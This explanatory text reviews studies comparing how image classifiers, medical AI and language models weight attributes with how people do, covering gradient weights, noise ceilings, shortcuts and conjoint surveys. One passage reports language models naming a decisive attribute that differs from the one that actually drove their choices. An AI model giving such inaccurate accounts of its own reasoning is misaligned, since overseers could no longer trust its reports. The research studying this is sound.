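Three of the network's four weights are within 0.01 of each other, so small changes in the weights can change its ranking. If the shape weight were 0.02 lower and the head weight 0.02 higher, the order would be shape (0.31), head (0.24), leg (0.23) and torso (0.22). Shape would still lead by 0.07, but the Spearman correlation with people would rise from −0.74 to 0. The tie between head and torso may exist only because Wang and Zhu published the weights to two decimals. With a third decimal, the correlation would be −0.6 if the head weight were larger and −0.8 if the torso weight were.

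In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same fragility in practice. They repeatedly ran SHAP, which estimates each attribute's contribution from random samples, on the same prediction by the same model. They then compared the differences between runs with benchmarks made from randomised weights and rankings. Almost no pair of runs exceeded the benchmark for numerical distance, but 24% to 49% of pairs exceeded the one for the top three attributes for one of their neural networks, depending on the data. On the largest credit dataset, two runs gave different top attributes 43% of the time. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many attributes had similar weights, so small changes could reorder them. They recommend reporting the spread over several runs instead of a single ranking.

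Gradients do not need random sampling, so recomputing Wang and Zhu's weights on the same network and images would give the same values. But similarly accurate models can rank attributes very differently. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) used Kendall's W to compare the attribute rankings of many such models on a scene-understanding task. W is 1 when all rankings are the same and 0 when they have nothing in common. It averaged 0.32 for one type of model and 0.07 for the other. If mammal networks vary as much, a second training run could produce quite a different table.

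Four attributes are also too few for a significance test on the ranking. They can be ordered in 24 ways, so if the two rankings were unrelated, the probability of perfect agreement or perfect reversal would be 2/24, or 0.083. No result on four attributes can therefore reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05. For the network's actual ranking, allowing for its tie, a third of the possible orders would give a correlation at least as far from 0 as −0.74. With five attributes, only perfect agreement or perfect reversal would be significant, and with six, a correlation of at least 0.89 in either direction would be enough.

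None of this shows that the network agrees with people. It means that the table provides very little evidence about the order, either way.

A test across people avoids the limit. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* recommends correlating the model with each person separately and, if there are at least 12 people, testing whether the correlations tend to fall on one side of zero. The mammal study had 79 people, which is enough, but Wang and Zhu published only the combined shares. The test would also treat the network as fixed, so a disagreement it found could generalize to other people but not to other networks.

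### Why shape might have come first

Wang and Zhu attribute the difference to having constrained only feature extraction. The classifier only had to classify well, so nothing pushed its weights towards people's. This is a good reason why the weights could differ, but it doesn't explain why shape got the largest one. The same explanation would fit equally well if the network had given legs the largest weight.

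Training the classifier several times would help test this explanation. If the lack of a constraint is the whole explanation, different attributes should rank first in different runs. If shape ranks first every time, something about the photographs or the blocks must favour it. Wang and Zhu do not report repeated runs or how much the weights varied between images. Constraining the classifier as well would show whether the gap can be closed, but not what caused it.

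There are at least three other explanations.

The simplest explanation is that the attributes overlap. An edge picture of a whole horse includes the edges of its head, so information about the head can reach the classifier through both the head block and the shape block. Suppose that a third of the weight on shape is really weight on the outline of the head. Moving that third to the head gives the head a weight of 0.33 and shape 0.22. The head then ranks first, as it does for people, and the Spearman correlation becomes 0.32. Nobody knows the right fraction, but it doesn't have to be large to reverse the conclusion. People, by contrast, sorted the word "shape", which most of them probably took to mean only the general outline, without the eyes, fur and markings that an edge filter also picks up.

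Another possibility is leakage, in which the blocks may carry information that their labels do not cover. None of the four attributes covers colour, although black and white patches are an obvious way to recognise a panda. The classification loss also trains the blocks, so training favours passing on any information that helps classify the animal. The shape block is a likely route for information about the patches, because the boundary between black and white fur is an edge.

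Some of Wang and Zhu's other results fit this suspicion. They scored how closely the redrawn pictures resembled the originals, with 1 meaning identical. VGG's blocks scored 0.95 to 0.98 for head, torso and leg but only 0.77 for shape. The attribute penalties also reduced squared error least for shape, by 43% compared with 58% to 75% for the others. The shape block, which has the most weight, therefore seems to match its label least well. However, fine lines are hard to redraw, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the block encodes something else.

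Wang and Zhu checked that the blocks respond to their attributes. For the head block, they removed the head from the picture, measured how much each neuron's activation fell, and counted the neurons with an above-average fall. The attribute blocks had more such neurons than ordinary networks on every mammal attribute. But this count does not measure how strongly a block responds. If the activations of four neurons fall by 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average fall is 2 and only one neuron counts. If they fall by 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, three count, although the response is far weaker. Wang and Zhu also did not report how removing the legs affects the head block, which would be a more direct test for leakage.

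Finally, shape's lead could come from the scale of the activations, which have no natural unit. Suppose the classifier relies equally on all four blocks, but the shape block's activations are two-thirds as large as the others'. Its gradient would have to be 1.5 times as large to have the same effect. Dividing 1, 1, 1 and 1.5 by their total gives 0.22, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.33, which almost exactly matches the network's row in the table. Wang and Zhu do not report the size of the activations or how they pooled gradients, so this explanation, like the others, can't be confirmed or ruled out.

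Three tests can help distinguish the four explanations. Rescaling the gradients by how much each block's output varies would remove any effect of scale. Painting over the panda's patches while keeping its outline would reveal any leakage of markings. Replacing the edge pictures with plain silhouettes would reduce the overlap with facial features, although a silhouette still includes the outline of the head. Overlap is the hardest explanation to dismiss because it follows from how the shape pictures were made.

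The choice of VGG may matter too. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity Judgments*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained six image networks to predict how authentic people think AI-generated pictures look, then made Grad-CAM heat maps for ten versions of each. Maps from the same architecture were very similar, with average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99, partly because they retrained only the last few layers. Different architectures often highlighted different regions. Unlike the other four networks, the two VGG networks had learned to predict ratings of image quality, which usually go together with ratings of authenticity, and predicted almost nothing about authenticity beyond that. A result from VGG alone is therefore a poor guide to what ResNet-50 or AlexNet would do with the same mammals.

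### The noise ceiling

The comparison so far has treated people's weights as one fixed list, but people disagree, so no single ranking can agree perfectly with all of them. The noise ceiling is the agreement we would expect a perfect model to reach given this disagreement.

Suppose three people rank four attributes like this:

| | Head | Torso | Shape | Leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
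| Ben | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Cem | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Averaging each attribute's ranks and then ranking the averages gives the ranking with the highest average Spearman correlation, as *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) explains. In this study, that ranking is head, torso, shape, leg, and it correlates with the three people's rankings at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8. The average, 0.87, is an upper bound because no other ranking can do better on these three people. It is slightly too high, because each person's answers helped determine the ranking used to predict them. For a lower bound, researchers leave each person out in turn and predict their ranking from the others'. The correlations are then 1.0, 0.63 and 0.63, which average 0.75.

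A network with an average correlation of 0.80 would thus be within the ceiling, so its distance from 1 would not count against it. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, researchers cannot statistically reject a model that is not significantly below the ceiling, and would need more data to find any remaining faults. A low ceiling therefore makes it easier for a poor model to pass.

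When a study uses average ratings instead of individual rankings, researchers can estimate the ceiling by splitting the participants in half. Re Depaolini and Hasson had authenticity ratings from 25 people. Average ratings from random halves correlated at 0.50, or 0.67 after a standard correction for the smaller groups. The square root of 0.67 is 0.82, the highest correlation they would expect between any model and the average ratings. They then allowed for the model's own noise. Ten versions of one network correlated with one another at 0.91, so the ceiling for a single version was √(0.67 × 0.91) = 0.78. The best networks reached about 0.63.

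*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (Sun, Tessier and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's attributes with those of experts. The model looks for cancer in microscope slides. It cuts each slide into small patches and selects 20 of them. A model that matches images to text then scores these patches against phrases such as "enlarged nuclei". The final output is a weighted sum of the scores, so Sun and colleagues could see how much each attribute contributed.

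Three pathologists then examined ten slides from each of two collections, Camelyon16 (lymph nodes checked for the spread of breast cancer) and PANDA (prostate biopsies). They saw the model's classification and its 20 patches, and chose the five most significant attributes from a list. The measure of agreement is top-five overlap.

| Average overlap of top five | Camelyon16 | PANDA |
|---|---|---|
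| Between pairs of pathologists | 0.60, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.50 |
| Model with each pathologist | 0.38, 0.55, 0.53 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.38 |
| Expected from random picks | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The figures for random picks are 5/13 and 5/14, because the lists had 13 and 14 attributes. On Camelyon16, the model averaged 0.49 out of a maximum of 1, while the pathologists averaged 0.62 with each other, so the model covered a little under half of the distance from chance to their level. On PANDA, the model averaged 0.36, the same as random picks would, while the pathologists averaged 0.49.

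Sun and colleagues conclude that the model's attributes align with those the pathologists use. Their evidence is that, in each collection, three of the model's five most frequent attributes are also among the pathologists' five most frequent. This is weak support, because random lists would share at least three about 20% to 25% of the time. The contrast with the slide-by-slide results on PANDA also suggests that the model may pick attributes that are plausible for prostate cancer in general, but not the ones that pathologists notice in a particular slide.

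All of these figures are rough because they come from three pathologists and twenty slides. The list for Camelyon16 also contains both "enlarged nuclei" and "large nuclei", and the measure counts choosing one instead of the other as a disagreement, which lowers both the overlap between pathologists and the model's overlap with them. The pathologists also judged only the patches that the model had selected. Without the branch that selects them, the part of the model that uses attributes classified 62% of the Camelyon16 slides correctly, compared with 90% for the full model. Much of the full model's accuracy therefore depends on patch selection, which the attribute weights do not describe.

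Agreement between pairs of experts slightly underestimates the ceiling, because a good model can predict the consensus, which is usually closer to each expert than the experts are to each other. Ann, Ben and Cem have an average pairwise correlation of 0.67, below even the lower bound of 0.75. A model that reaches 0.67 may still have room to improve.

A low overlap can also be a good result if people overlap just as little with one another. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports an average overlap of 0.27 between the features a system gave as its reasons and those that clinicians chose for the same skin lesions, compared with 0.28 between clinicians. The study used the Dice coefficient, which equals top-k overlap when both lists have the same length. The system was about as close to a clinician as another clinician was, even though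 its score was lower than the pathology model's on PANDA. The overlap also varied by diagnosis. It was 0.46 when the system and the clinician both diagnosed melanoma, and 0.23 when both diagnosed a harmless mole.

Calculating a ceiling for the mammal study requires the individual rankings. If the published shares are first-place votes, though, they give a rough ceiling for the top attribute. Two randomly chosen participants would name the same top attribute 30% of the time. The best single answer, "head", would match 44% of participants, so the ceiling would be 44% rather than 100%. The network's answer, "shape", would match 18%, which is still well below that.

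### Running the comparison again

A better version of the mammal study would give people and networks the same task, classifying the same photographs of the same five animals. It would define "shape" the same way for both, for example as a filled silhouette, and include colour and markings among the attributes. With six or more attributes, it would be possible to test the ranking, provided the attributes can vary separately.

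The weights for people and networks should come from the same procedure. One that works for both is to hide or alter an attribute and record the loss of accuracy. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) does this by suppressing particular features in images and comparing people's accuracy with that of a ResNet-50. It also reports noise ceilings of 0.54 for people and 0.65 for the networks. Researchers could still compute gradient weights as a second measure, but they would need to check how well it agrees with the first.

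Each architecture needs perhaps ten training runs, as in Re Depaolini and Hasson's study. The comparison should cover at least two or three architectures. Researchers should also keep every person's weights, so that they can correlate each run's weights with each person's and see whether the disagreement comes from most people or from a few.

The report should give the raw weights with their signs, the rule for pooling them, and how much they vary across images and runs. It should show agreement next to the noise ceiling and the scores for equal and shuffled weights. An invented result might read: "Silhouette outranked the head in 27 of 30 training runs. The average rank correlation between a run and a person was 0.20, compared with 0 for shuffled weights and a noise ceiling of 0.55 to 0.62." A reader could then tell that the networks consistently favour the silhouette over the head, that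 they agree with people slightly more than chance would predict, and that disagreement among people does not explain most of the shortfall.

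## When and why image classifiers weight attributes differently from people

Training usually rewards an image classifier only for predicting the right labels, so it can come to rely on any attribute that predicts them in the training data, whether or not a person would use it. Wang and Zhu could only guess why their mammal network gave most weight to shape. Other researchers have deliberately introduced a cause or compared several classifiers, which makes their results easier to interpret.

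### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what people take to define the class. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan added a small coloured square to the top-left corner of pictures of handwritten digits. In one training set, each digit had its own colour, such as red for 0 and orange for 1, so colour was a shortcut. In the other, the colours were random. They trained a simple network on each set.

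Both networks did very well on test pictures with matching colours. When Bang and colleagues randomised the colours, the network that had learned from matching colours lost more than half its accuracy. Because this was an intervention, it shows directly that the network relied on the square. The network still got 46% of the digits right, and guessing would get about 10%, so it must have learned something about the digits too.

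Randomising the colours requires knowing what the shortcut is. Bang and colleagues wanted a measure that would raise the alarm without that knowledge, which they call explanation alignment. They compute a saliency map for each picture, which scores every pixel by its importance to the output (here, by its gradient). They then compare the map with the region that people would consider relevant, and average the result over the whole collection. One way to compare them is to check whether the most salient pixel lies inside the region. The other is to measure how far the region H overlaps with the set S of highly salient pixels:

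overlap = (pixels in both H and S) / (pixels in H or S or both).

If H has 100 pixels, S has 60 and they share 40, the overlap is 40/120, or 0.33.

| | Trained on random colours | Trained on matching colours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with matching colours | 0.981 | 0.996 |
| Accuracy with random colours | 0.981 | 0.461 |
| Most salient pixel on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Most salient pixel in the square | 0.0% | 93.7% |
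| Overlap with the digit | 0.294 | 0.087 |

The gradients and the intervention give the same answer about which network used the square. But even in the network with no shortcut available, the most salient pixel was off the digit in 30% of the pictures. Some of this is probably noise, and some may be legitimate, since the blank space beside a stroke distinguishes a 3 from an 8. A low score is therefore hard to interpret without a similar network known to be free of shortcuts to compare against, and researchers rarely have one.

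Explanation alignment also compares image regions rather than attribute weights. The saliency map shows that the network responds to something in the corner, but only the experiment with random colours shows that it responds to the colour there. As Bang and colleagues point out, a network can use exactly the right part of a photograph of an apple and still rely only on the apple's red colour.

Bang and colleagues' second test used a shortcut that occurs naturally. In a collection of celebrity photographs, people with black hair are more likely to be smiling than people with blond hair. They exaggerated this tendency to 100 to 1 in the training set and 10 to 1 in the test set, then trained a network to detect smiles. It classified 93.6% of the test photographs correctly, slightly more than a network trained on balanced data (91.8%). On a balanced test set, its accuracy fell to 66.2%. It was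 right more than 99% of the time for the two common combinations of hair and expression, but only 15% and 47% for the two rare ones.

The saliency maps showed the same problem. The most salient point was on the mouth in none of the photographs for the biased network and in 26.3% for the balanced one. The balanced network's figure is low because it often responded to the cheeks and eyes, which also change when people smile. Bang and colleagues drew the "human" region around the corners of the mouth, which other annotators had marked for a different purpose, and nobody had asked people how they recognise a smile. If the region had been the whole face, the balanced network would have scored much higher.

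### Differences between training runs

Removing a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a network will rely on the attributes people use, or even on the same attributes each time it is trained. Bang and colleagues trained three smile detectors with the same design on the same balanced set of photographs. The detectors had almost identical accuracy but different saliency maps.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
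|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 92% | 93% |
| Most salient point on the mouth | 84.0% | 0.2% | 39.0% |
| Most salient point on the nose | 2.0% | 54.3% | 29.8% |
| Most salient point on the eyes | 0.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% |

A researcher who had trained only one network might have concluded that networks rely on the mouth, as people presumably do, or that they don't, depending on whether it was run A or run B. The mammal study used only one network, so its result could also depend on the training run.

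This result is based only on gradients. Bang and colleagues did not cover the mouths to see whether run A lost more accuracy than run B. That test would also have helped check their suggestion that a network like run B would suit a place where people wear masks. The maps came from Grad-CAM, which is coarse, and the nose is just above the mouth, so a small shift in a blurred peak could make the runs look more different than they are.

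### Attributes that experts do not use

In the digit and smile experiments, researchers knew the shortcut because they had created or exaggerated it. Classifiers that people use outside such experiments can combine several sensible attributes with several dubious ones. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that can be used to tell melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless look-alikes such as moles. DeepDerm and ModelDerm came from academic research, and Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are phone apps. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, is a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 competition.

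Saliency maps would have been little help because the relevant attributes of skin overlap and appear as differences in texture and tone, as Su-In Lee, who co-led the study, explains in the Allen School's *More than skin deep*.

DeGrave and colleagues instead used counterfactual images, which are versions of a photograph altered so that the classifier gives a different answer. Their audit had four steps.

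1. They trained an image generator for each classifier to alter photographs so that the classifier's output moved to a requested level. The generator also had to keep the result realistic and close enough to the original that it could undo the change. They did this separately for dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and for clinical images from ordinary cameras.
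2. For each photograph, the generator made one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. DeGrave and colleagues discarded pairs with visible flaws and kept 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs that worked for all five classifiers.
3. Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs without knowing which version was which. They chose the one that looked more like melanoma and listed the attributes that differed. They began in their own words and later could also pick from a list based on those descriptions.
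4. For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues counted how often the dermatologists noted each attribute and whether it was stronger in the benign or the malignant version. They assigned the attribute a direction if one count was at least twice the other.

A darker lesion was the most often noted difference for every classifier and both kinds of image, and it appeared in most pairs. It usually pushed the answer towards "malignant", as it does for dermatologists. The top attribute therefore matched, but lower-ranked attributes matched less well.

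| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | yes, malignant |
| Atypical pigment network | malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | yes, malignant |
| More colours in the lesion | usually malignant | yes, malignant |
| Blue-white veil | usually malignant, most prominent for SIIM-ISIC | yes, malignant |
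| Darker surrounding skin | malignant on clinical images, most prominent for SIIM-ISIC | not an established sign |
| Pinker surrounding skin | benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma | not an established sign |
| More textured surrounding skin | benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm, rarely noted for the others | not an established sign |
| Hair | usually benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant on clinical ones | not an established sign |
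| Brown spots on surrounding skin | differs between classifiers | not in diagnostic guidelines |

Some of the dubious attributes may carry real information. Brown spots can indicate age or exposure to the sun, which raises the risk of melanoma, and hair can indicate where on the body a lesion is. Pinkness is harder to justify because it often covered the whole image and so probably came from the lighting or the camera's colour settings.

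The classifiers also differed from one another, perhaps partly because of their training data. ModelDerm treated darker lesions as less suspicious only on dermoscopic images, which were absent from its training data. SIIM-ISIC, for which darker surrounding skin was most prominent, was trained only on light skin. This raises a concern about patients with dark skin, although DeGrave and colleagues could not tell from the altered images whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or lighting. They also could not isolate the effect of the training data, because the five classifiers differ in design and image processing too.

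To measure overall agreement, DeGrave and colleagues compared the dermatologists' choice of the more suspicious image in each pair with the classifier's. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two judges agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative kappa means less. The classifiers mostly agreed with the dermatologists. Scanoma agreed with them most on both clinical and dermoscopic images, while ModelDerm agreed poorly on clinical images and had a negative kappa on dermoscopic ones. However, SIIM-ISIC was more accurate than Scanoma and all the other classifiers on clinical images.

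### Why frequency is only a rough weight

DeGrave and colleagues warn that the share of pairs in which dermatologists noted an attribute depends on several things besides the attribute's weight, including how many photographs the attribute is relevant to and which changes the generator tends to make. It also depends on what dermatologists can see. Suppose a faint change in texture has a large effect on a classifier and an obvious change in hair has a small one. If dermatologists notice the texture in 10% of pairs and the hair in 40%, treating these shares as weights would give hair four times the weight of texture.

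Their own follow-up experiment illustrates the problem. They changed the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by computer and recorded how each classifier's output moved. Pinker images got more benign answers from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma, which confirmed the directions from the counterfactual images. The sizes did not match as well. Dermatologists had noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but the largest change in output was DeepDerm's, a fall of 0.17. (Outputs from different classifiers are not necessarily on the same scale, so this comparison is rough too.)

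The audit uses interventions, changing images and checking the classifier's answer, but the counterfactual images usually change several attributes together. Colour was the only attribute that DeGrave and colleagues changed by itself, so the evidence for pinkness is stronger than the evidence for hair or brown spots.

The evidence about human weights is weaker still. DeGrave and colleagues relied on the medical literature and expert opinion for how dermatologists use each attribute, and did not estimate any dermatologist's weights. Their results show that classifiers use attributes that dermatologists don't, and sometimes use shared attributes in the opposite direction, but cannot show whether a classifier gives a shared attribute too much or too little weight.

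### Visual and semantic properties

A classifier might also represent different kinds of properties than people do, even if it has learned no obvious shortcut. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied this using a task in which people see three objects and pick the odd one out. They compared 4.7 million human choices, covering 1,854 objects, with choices derived from VGG-16, a larger relative of the mammal network. For each set of three images, they found the two with the most similar activations in the network's second-to-last layer and counted the remaining image as the network's choice.

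They then looked for a short list of dimensions that could predict each set of choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network. Every object has a score of zero or more on each dimension. The similarity of two objects is the product of their scores on each dimension, summed over all dimensions. The more similar two objects are, the more likely they are to be paired.

Two members of the research team labelled each dimension as semantic (such as "food"), visual (such as "round" or "green"), mixed or unclear, without knowing which dimensions came from people. They agreed on 82% of the labels, and a third person settled the rest. Most human dimensions were semantic, while the network had a larger share of visual and mixed ones. Four other networks showed the same pattern.

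To find out which dimensions mattered for a choice, Mahner and colleagues removed them one at a time and recorded how the predicted probability changed. Suppose there are only two dimensions, with these scores:

| | Animal | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cat | 2 | 0 |
| Lettuce | 0 | 1 |

The frog and the cat have a similarity of 4, the frog and the lettuce 0.5, and the cat and the lettuce 0. The probability of pairing the frog with the cat, which leaves the lettuce as the odd one out, is

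e⁴ / (e⁴ + e^0.5 + e⁰) = 0.95.

This probability falls to 0.27 without the animal dimension but rises slightly to 0.96 without the green dimension, so the choice depends on the animal dimension.

Mahner and colleagues repeated this for 10 million sets of three objects. The most influential dimension was usually semantic for people and more often visual or mixed for the network. In many cases, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions.

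Dimensions with similar labels could also differ. The best-matched pairs of human and network dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but the network's animal dimension gave low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and mesh. This may be because animals often appear behind bars in photographs, in which case the dimension itself would rely partly on a shortcut.

These results concern how people and networks represent objects, not the weights they use to classify them. A network can represent a property without using it to decide the class, as with the colour of the bars in Schrouff and colleagues' experiment. People may also use different properties for different tasks. Someone who groups a frog with a cat because both are animals may still recognise the frog by its outline and colour. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that rapid object recognition in people may be largely visual.

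The removal test intervenes only on the list of dimensions fitted to the choices, not on the network or on people's minds. Mahner and colleagues also edited the colour, shape and background of some images, and the network's dimensions mostly responded as their labels predicted. They used gradients to map which parts of an image a dimension depended on, and to help generate images that scored highly on it.

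The visual bias was smaller, but still present, in CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. Learning from language might therefore bring a network's representations closer to people's, but CLIP's training images also differ from those of ordinary classifiers, so the captions may not be why the bias was smaller.

### Data preparation and redundant attributes

How researchers prepare the data may affect which attributes a model depends on. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) compared small diagnostic models with rules that would let a clinician diagnose a patient immediately. The models took tables of yes-or-no attributes as input instead of images, though one table's attributes were measurements of cell nuclei in microscope images.

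Sonna and Grastien called a combination of attributes critical if everyone in the training data who had it also had a positive diagnosis. For breast cancer, the critical combination was low values for both concave points (dents in the outline of the nuclei) and texture, which covered 180 of 569 tumours. For heart disease, it was being a woman with typical angina and no major vessels coloured in a type of X-ray, which covered 37 of 303 patients. Sonna and Grastien trained three kinds of model on each dataset, and every model diagnosed all the critical cases correctly.

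They then tested whether each diagnosis depended on the critical attributes. They counted a case as aligned if changing those attributes could alter the diagnosis while the patient's other attributes stayed fixed, and as misaligned otherwise. The test therefore measures whether the critical attributes are jointly necessary, and it uses no gradients. When attributes are yes-or-no, researchers can prove what the model would do for every combination, which amounts to an exhaustive intervention on its inputs.

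The best model was aligned in only about 14% of critical cases on the breast cancer data, but in more than 94% on the heart data, where the worst model was aligned in about 86%. Sonna and Grastien suggest that the results differed because they used clinical thresholds to turn the heart measurements into yes-or-no attributes, but split the breast cancer measurements at the median. They did not test this, which would have required preparing the same dataset both ways.

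Redundancy could also explain the difference. The breast cancer data include the radius, perimeter and area of the same nuclei, which measure nearly the same thing, so a model can easily reach its diagnosis without the critical attributes. Suppose a model gives one point for each of eight attributes and needs five points for a positive diagnosis. A patient with all eight would still score six without the two critical ones, so the case is misaligned even though the critical attributes count as much as the others. If the model needed seven points, the same case would be aligned, just as necessity in the horse scorer depended on how close the decision was.

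The rules representing human judgment in this study are also doubtful, because no clinician supplied or checked them. Sonna and Grastien may also have made a more basic mistake by swapping the labels in the breast cancer analysis. They count 357 tumours as positive, which is the number of benign tumours in this widely used dataset, and nuclei with few dents in their outlines are more typical of benign tumours than of cancer. If the labels were swapped, their rule describes when a tumour is probably harmless. The study is still evidence that a model's dependence on a given set of attributes can vary greatly between datasets, but not that the heart models reason like cardiologists.

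### Larger and more accurate models

More accurate image classifiers do not always weight attributes more like people do, so these differences may not simply be mistakes. Bang and colleagues studied 195 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks had 1 million to 200 million parameters, and their accuracies spanned more than 25 percentage points. Explanation alignment was low in some highly accurate networks and high in some inaccurate ones.

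All of this evidence comes from gradients, and the scores depended heavily on how Bang and colleagues used them. The overlap with the boxes annotators drew around objects ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, scored lower than convolutional networks, but this does not show that they rely less on the object, because plain gradients tend to highlight whole patches in a transformer. The choice between the two ways of comparing regions mattered much less, as they ranked the networks similarly (a correlation of 0.90).

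Bang and colleagues also found no correlation between a network's alignment and how accurately it classified a different collection of small images after learning from one example per class. They note that these images usually show a single object, so using the right part of the image may not have mattered much.

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 vision models using dimensions like those in the odd-one-out study. It measured how often each dimension reappeared in other models. Human raters judged 80% of the most widely shared dimensions to be semantic or mixed, and 78% of the least shared to have no clear meaning. The more widely shared a model's dimensions were, the better it tended to predict people's odd-one-out choices (a correlation of 0.76).

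How widely a model's dimensions were shared had almost no correlation with its number of parameters (0.08) or its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04). These figures don't show whether larger models are closer to people, and the study does not report the correlation between size and human agreement. If sharing correlates at 0.76 with human agreement and at 0.08 with size, that correlation could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.71.

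The training task appeared to matter more. Among networks with the same design and training images, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more widely shared dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise from a picture. Networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet did no better on this measure than similar networks trained on the standard version.

Even the widely shared dimensions predicted people's choices only modestly. When Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions in half, the more widely shared half predicted 42% of the choices and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The less shared dimensions contributed about as much as the others to a model's own similarity judgements, so they are not just noise. Most of the models came from a collection used in another group's 2024 study, and newer models may behave differently.

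## Attribute weights in language models and people

Most of the comparisons so far take the model's weights from a gradient or a heat map and the human weights from a survey, a drawn region or the medical literature, so the difference in method could explain any gap between them. Researchers can avoid this problem with language models, the systems behind chatbots, by describing the same options to a model and to people in the same words, recording what each chooses, and estimating both sets of weights with the same regression.

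### One regression for both deciders

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* uses a typical version of the regression. Models chose between two drugs, for example, that were each low, medium or high on four attributes, such as efficacy and safety. With the levels coded as −1, 0 and 1, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄,

where p is the probability of choosing option A and each d is A's level minus B's. The coefficients β₁ to β₄ are the decision weights. If safety has a weight of 1.5 and efficacy 1.0, a drug that is one level safer but two levels less effective gets 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, which is a probability of 0.38. That study tested only models, but the formula works equally well for a person's choices.

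Raw coefficients also depend on how consistently a person or model chooses. Suppose a person's weights are 1 and 0.5 and a model's are 4 and 2. Both give the first attribute twice the weight of the second. But when option A is one level better than option B on the first attribute and equal on the second, the person chooses A 73% of the time and the model 98%. Researchers who want to compare priorities should therefore compare the ratios between coefficients, or rescale the coefficients before comparing them.

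This design uses the same estimator for both sets of weights. It needs no access to a model's internals, so it works with commercial models that outsiders can only query. Because researchers write the options, they can usually vary the attributes independently.

The coefficients don't show how the model computes its choices. A person and a model could have identical coefficients and reach their decisions in quite different ways.

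Even so, the coefficients seem to reflect what a choice depends on. In 314 cases in *Superficial Beliefs*, the attribute a model named as decisive differed from the one that contributed most in the regression. Removing the attribute with the largest contribution changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. The models in these tests and the main experiments, which included GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, came from four families.

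Most of these tasks are choices or judgments, not classification. There is no correct jam to buy, for example, and the options usually come with their attributes already written out. A mismatch in weights therefore reflects different priorities between the model and people rather than a learned shortcut. It is also weak evidence about whether a network recognises a horse the way people do.

### Synthetic survey respondents

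Some researchers hope to use language models in place of survey participants, so it matters whether the models' weights match people's. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published conjoint studies from political science, on subjects such as immigration, housing and climate agreements. For each original participant, they told a model to answer as someone with the same demographics and showed it the same options.

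They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, avoiding the most advanced and expensive models. Newer models have since replaced all five.

| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| How often chosen options had each attribute level | every model passed in all 13 experimental set-ups |
| How often people and models chose each full combination of attributes | every model passed for one study and none for three; the rest depended on the model and its settings |
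| Choices of individual participants | no model passed |

The first two rows can differ because a model can match people on each attribute without matching them on combinations of attributes. Suppose half of the homes people chose were large and remote and half were small and central, while half of the homes a model chose were large and central and half were small and remote. The shares of large, small, central and remote homes would match exactly, but the model would never have chosen the same kind of home as people.

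The first test is also too easy. It requires a correlation above 0.7 between people's and the model's shares for all attribute levels, but attributes with fewer levels have larger shares regardless of preferences. In a design with one two-level attribute and one five-level attribute, where every level is equally common, random choices would give each level of the first attribute a share of 0.5 and each level of the second a share of 0.2. If people's shares were 0.6 and 0.4 for the first attribute and 0.24, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16 for the second, the correlation between the random shares and people's would be 0.92. Random choices would also pass the study's other test of these shares, with an average distance of 0.06 against a limit of 0.3. Passing in all 13 set-ups is therefore weak evidence that the models weighted attributes as people do.

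A better comparison uses the average marginal component effect, which measures how much an attribute level changes the probability that someone chooses an option, averaged over the other attributes. If people choose 55% of the job candidates with a degree and 45% of those without one, the effect of a degree is 10 percentage points. The models usually got the direction of these effects right. Their estimates correlated strongly with people's in the studies of immigration and climate agreements, but only weakly in some of the others.

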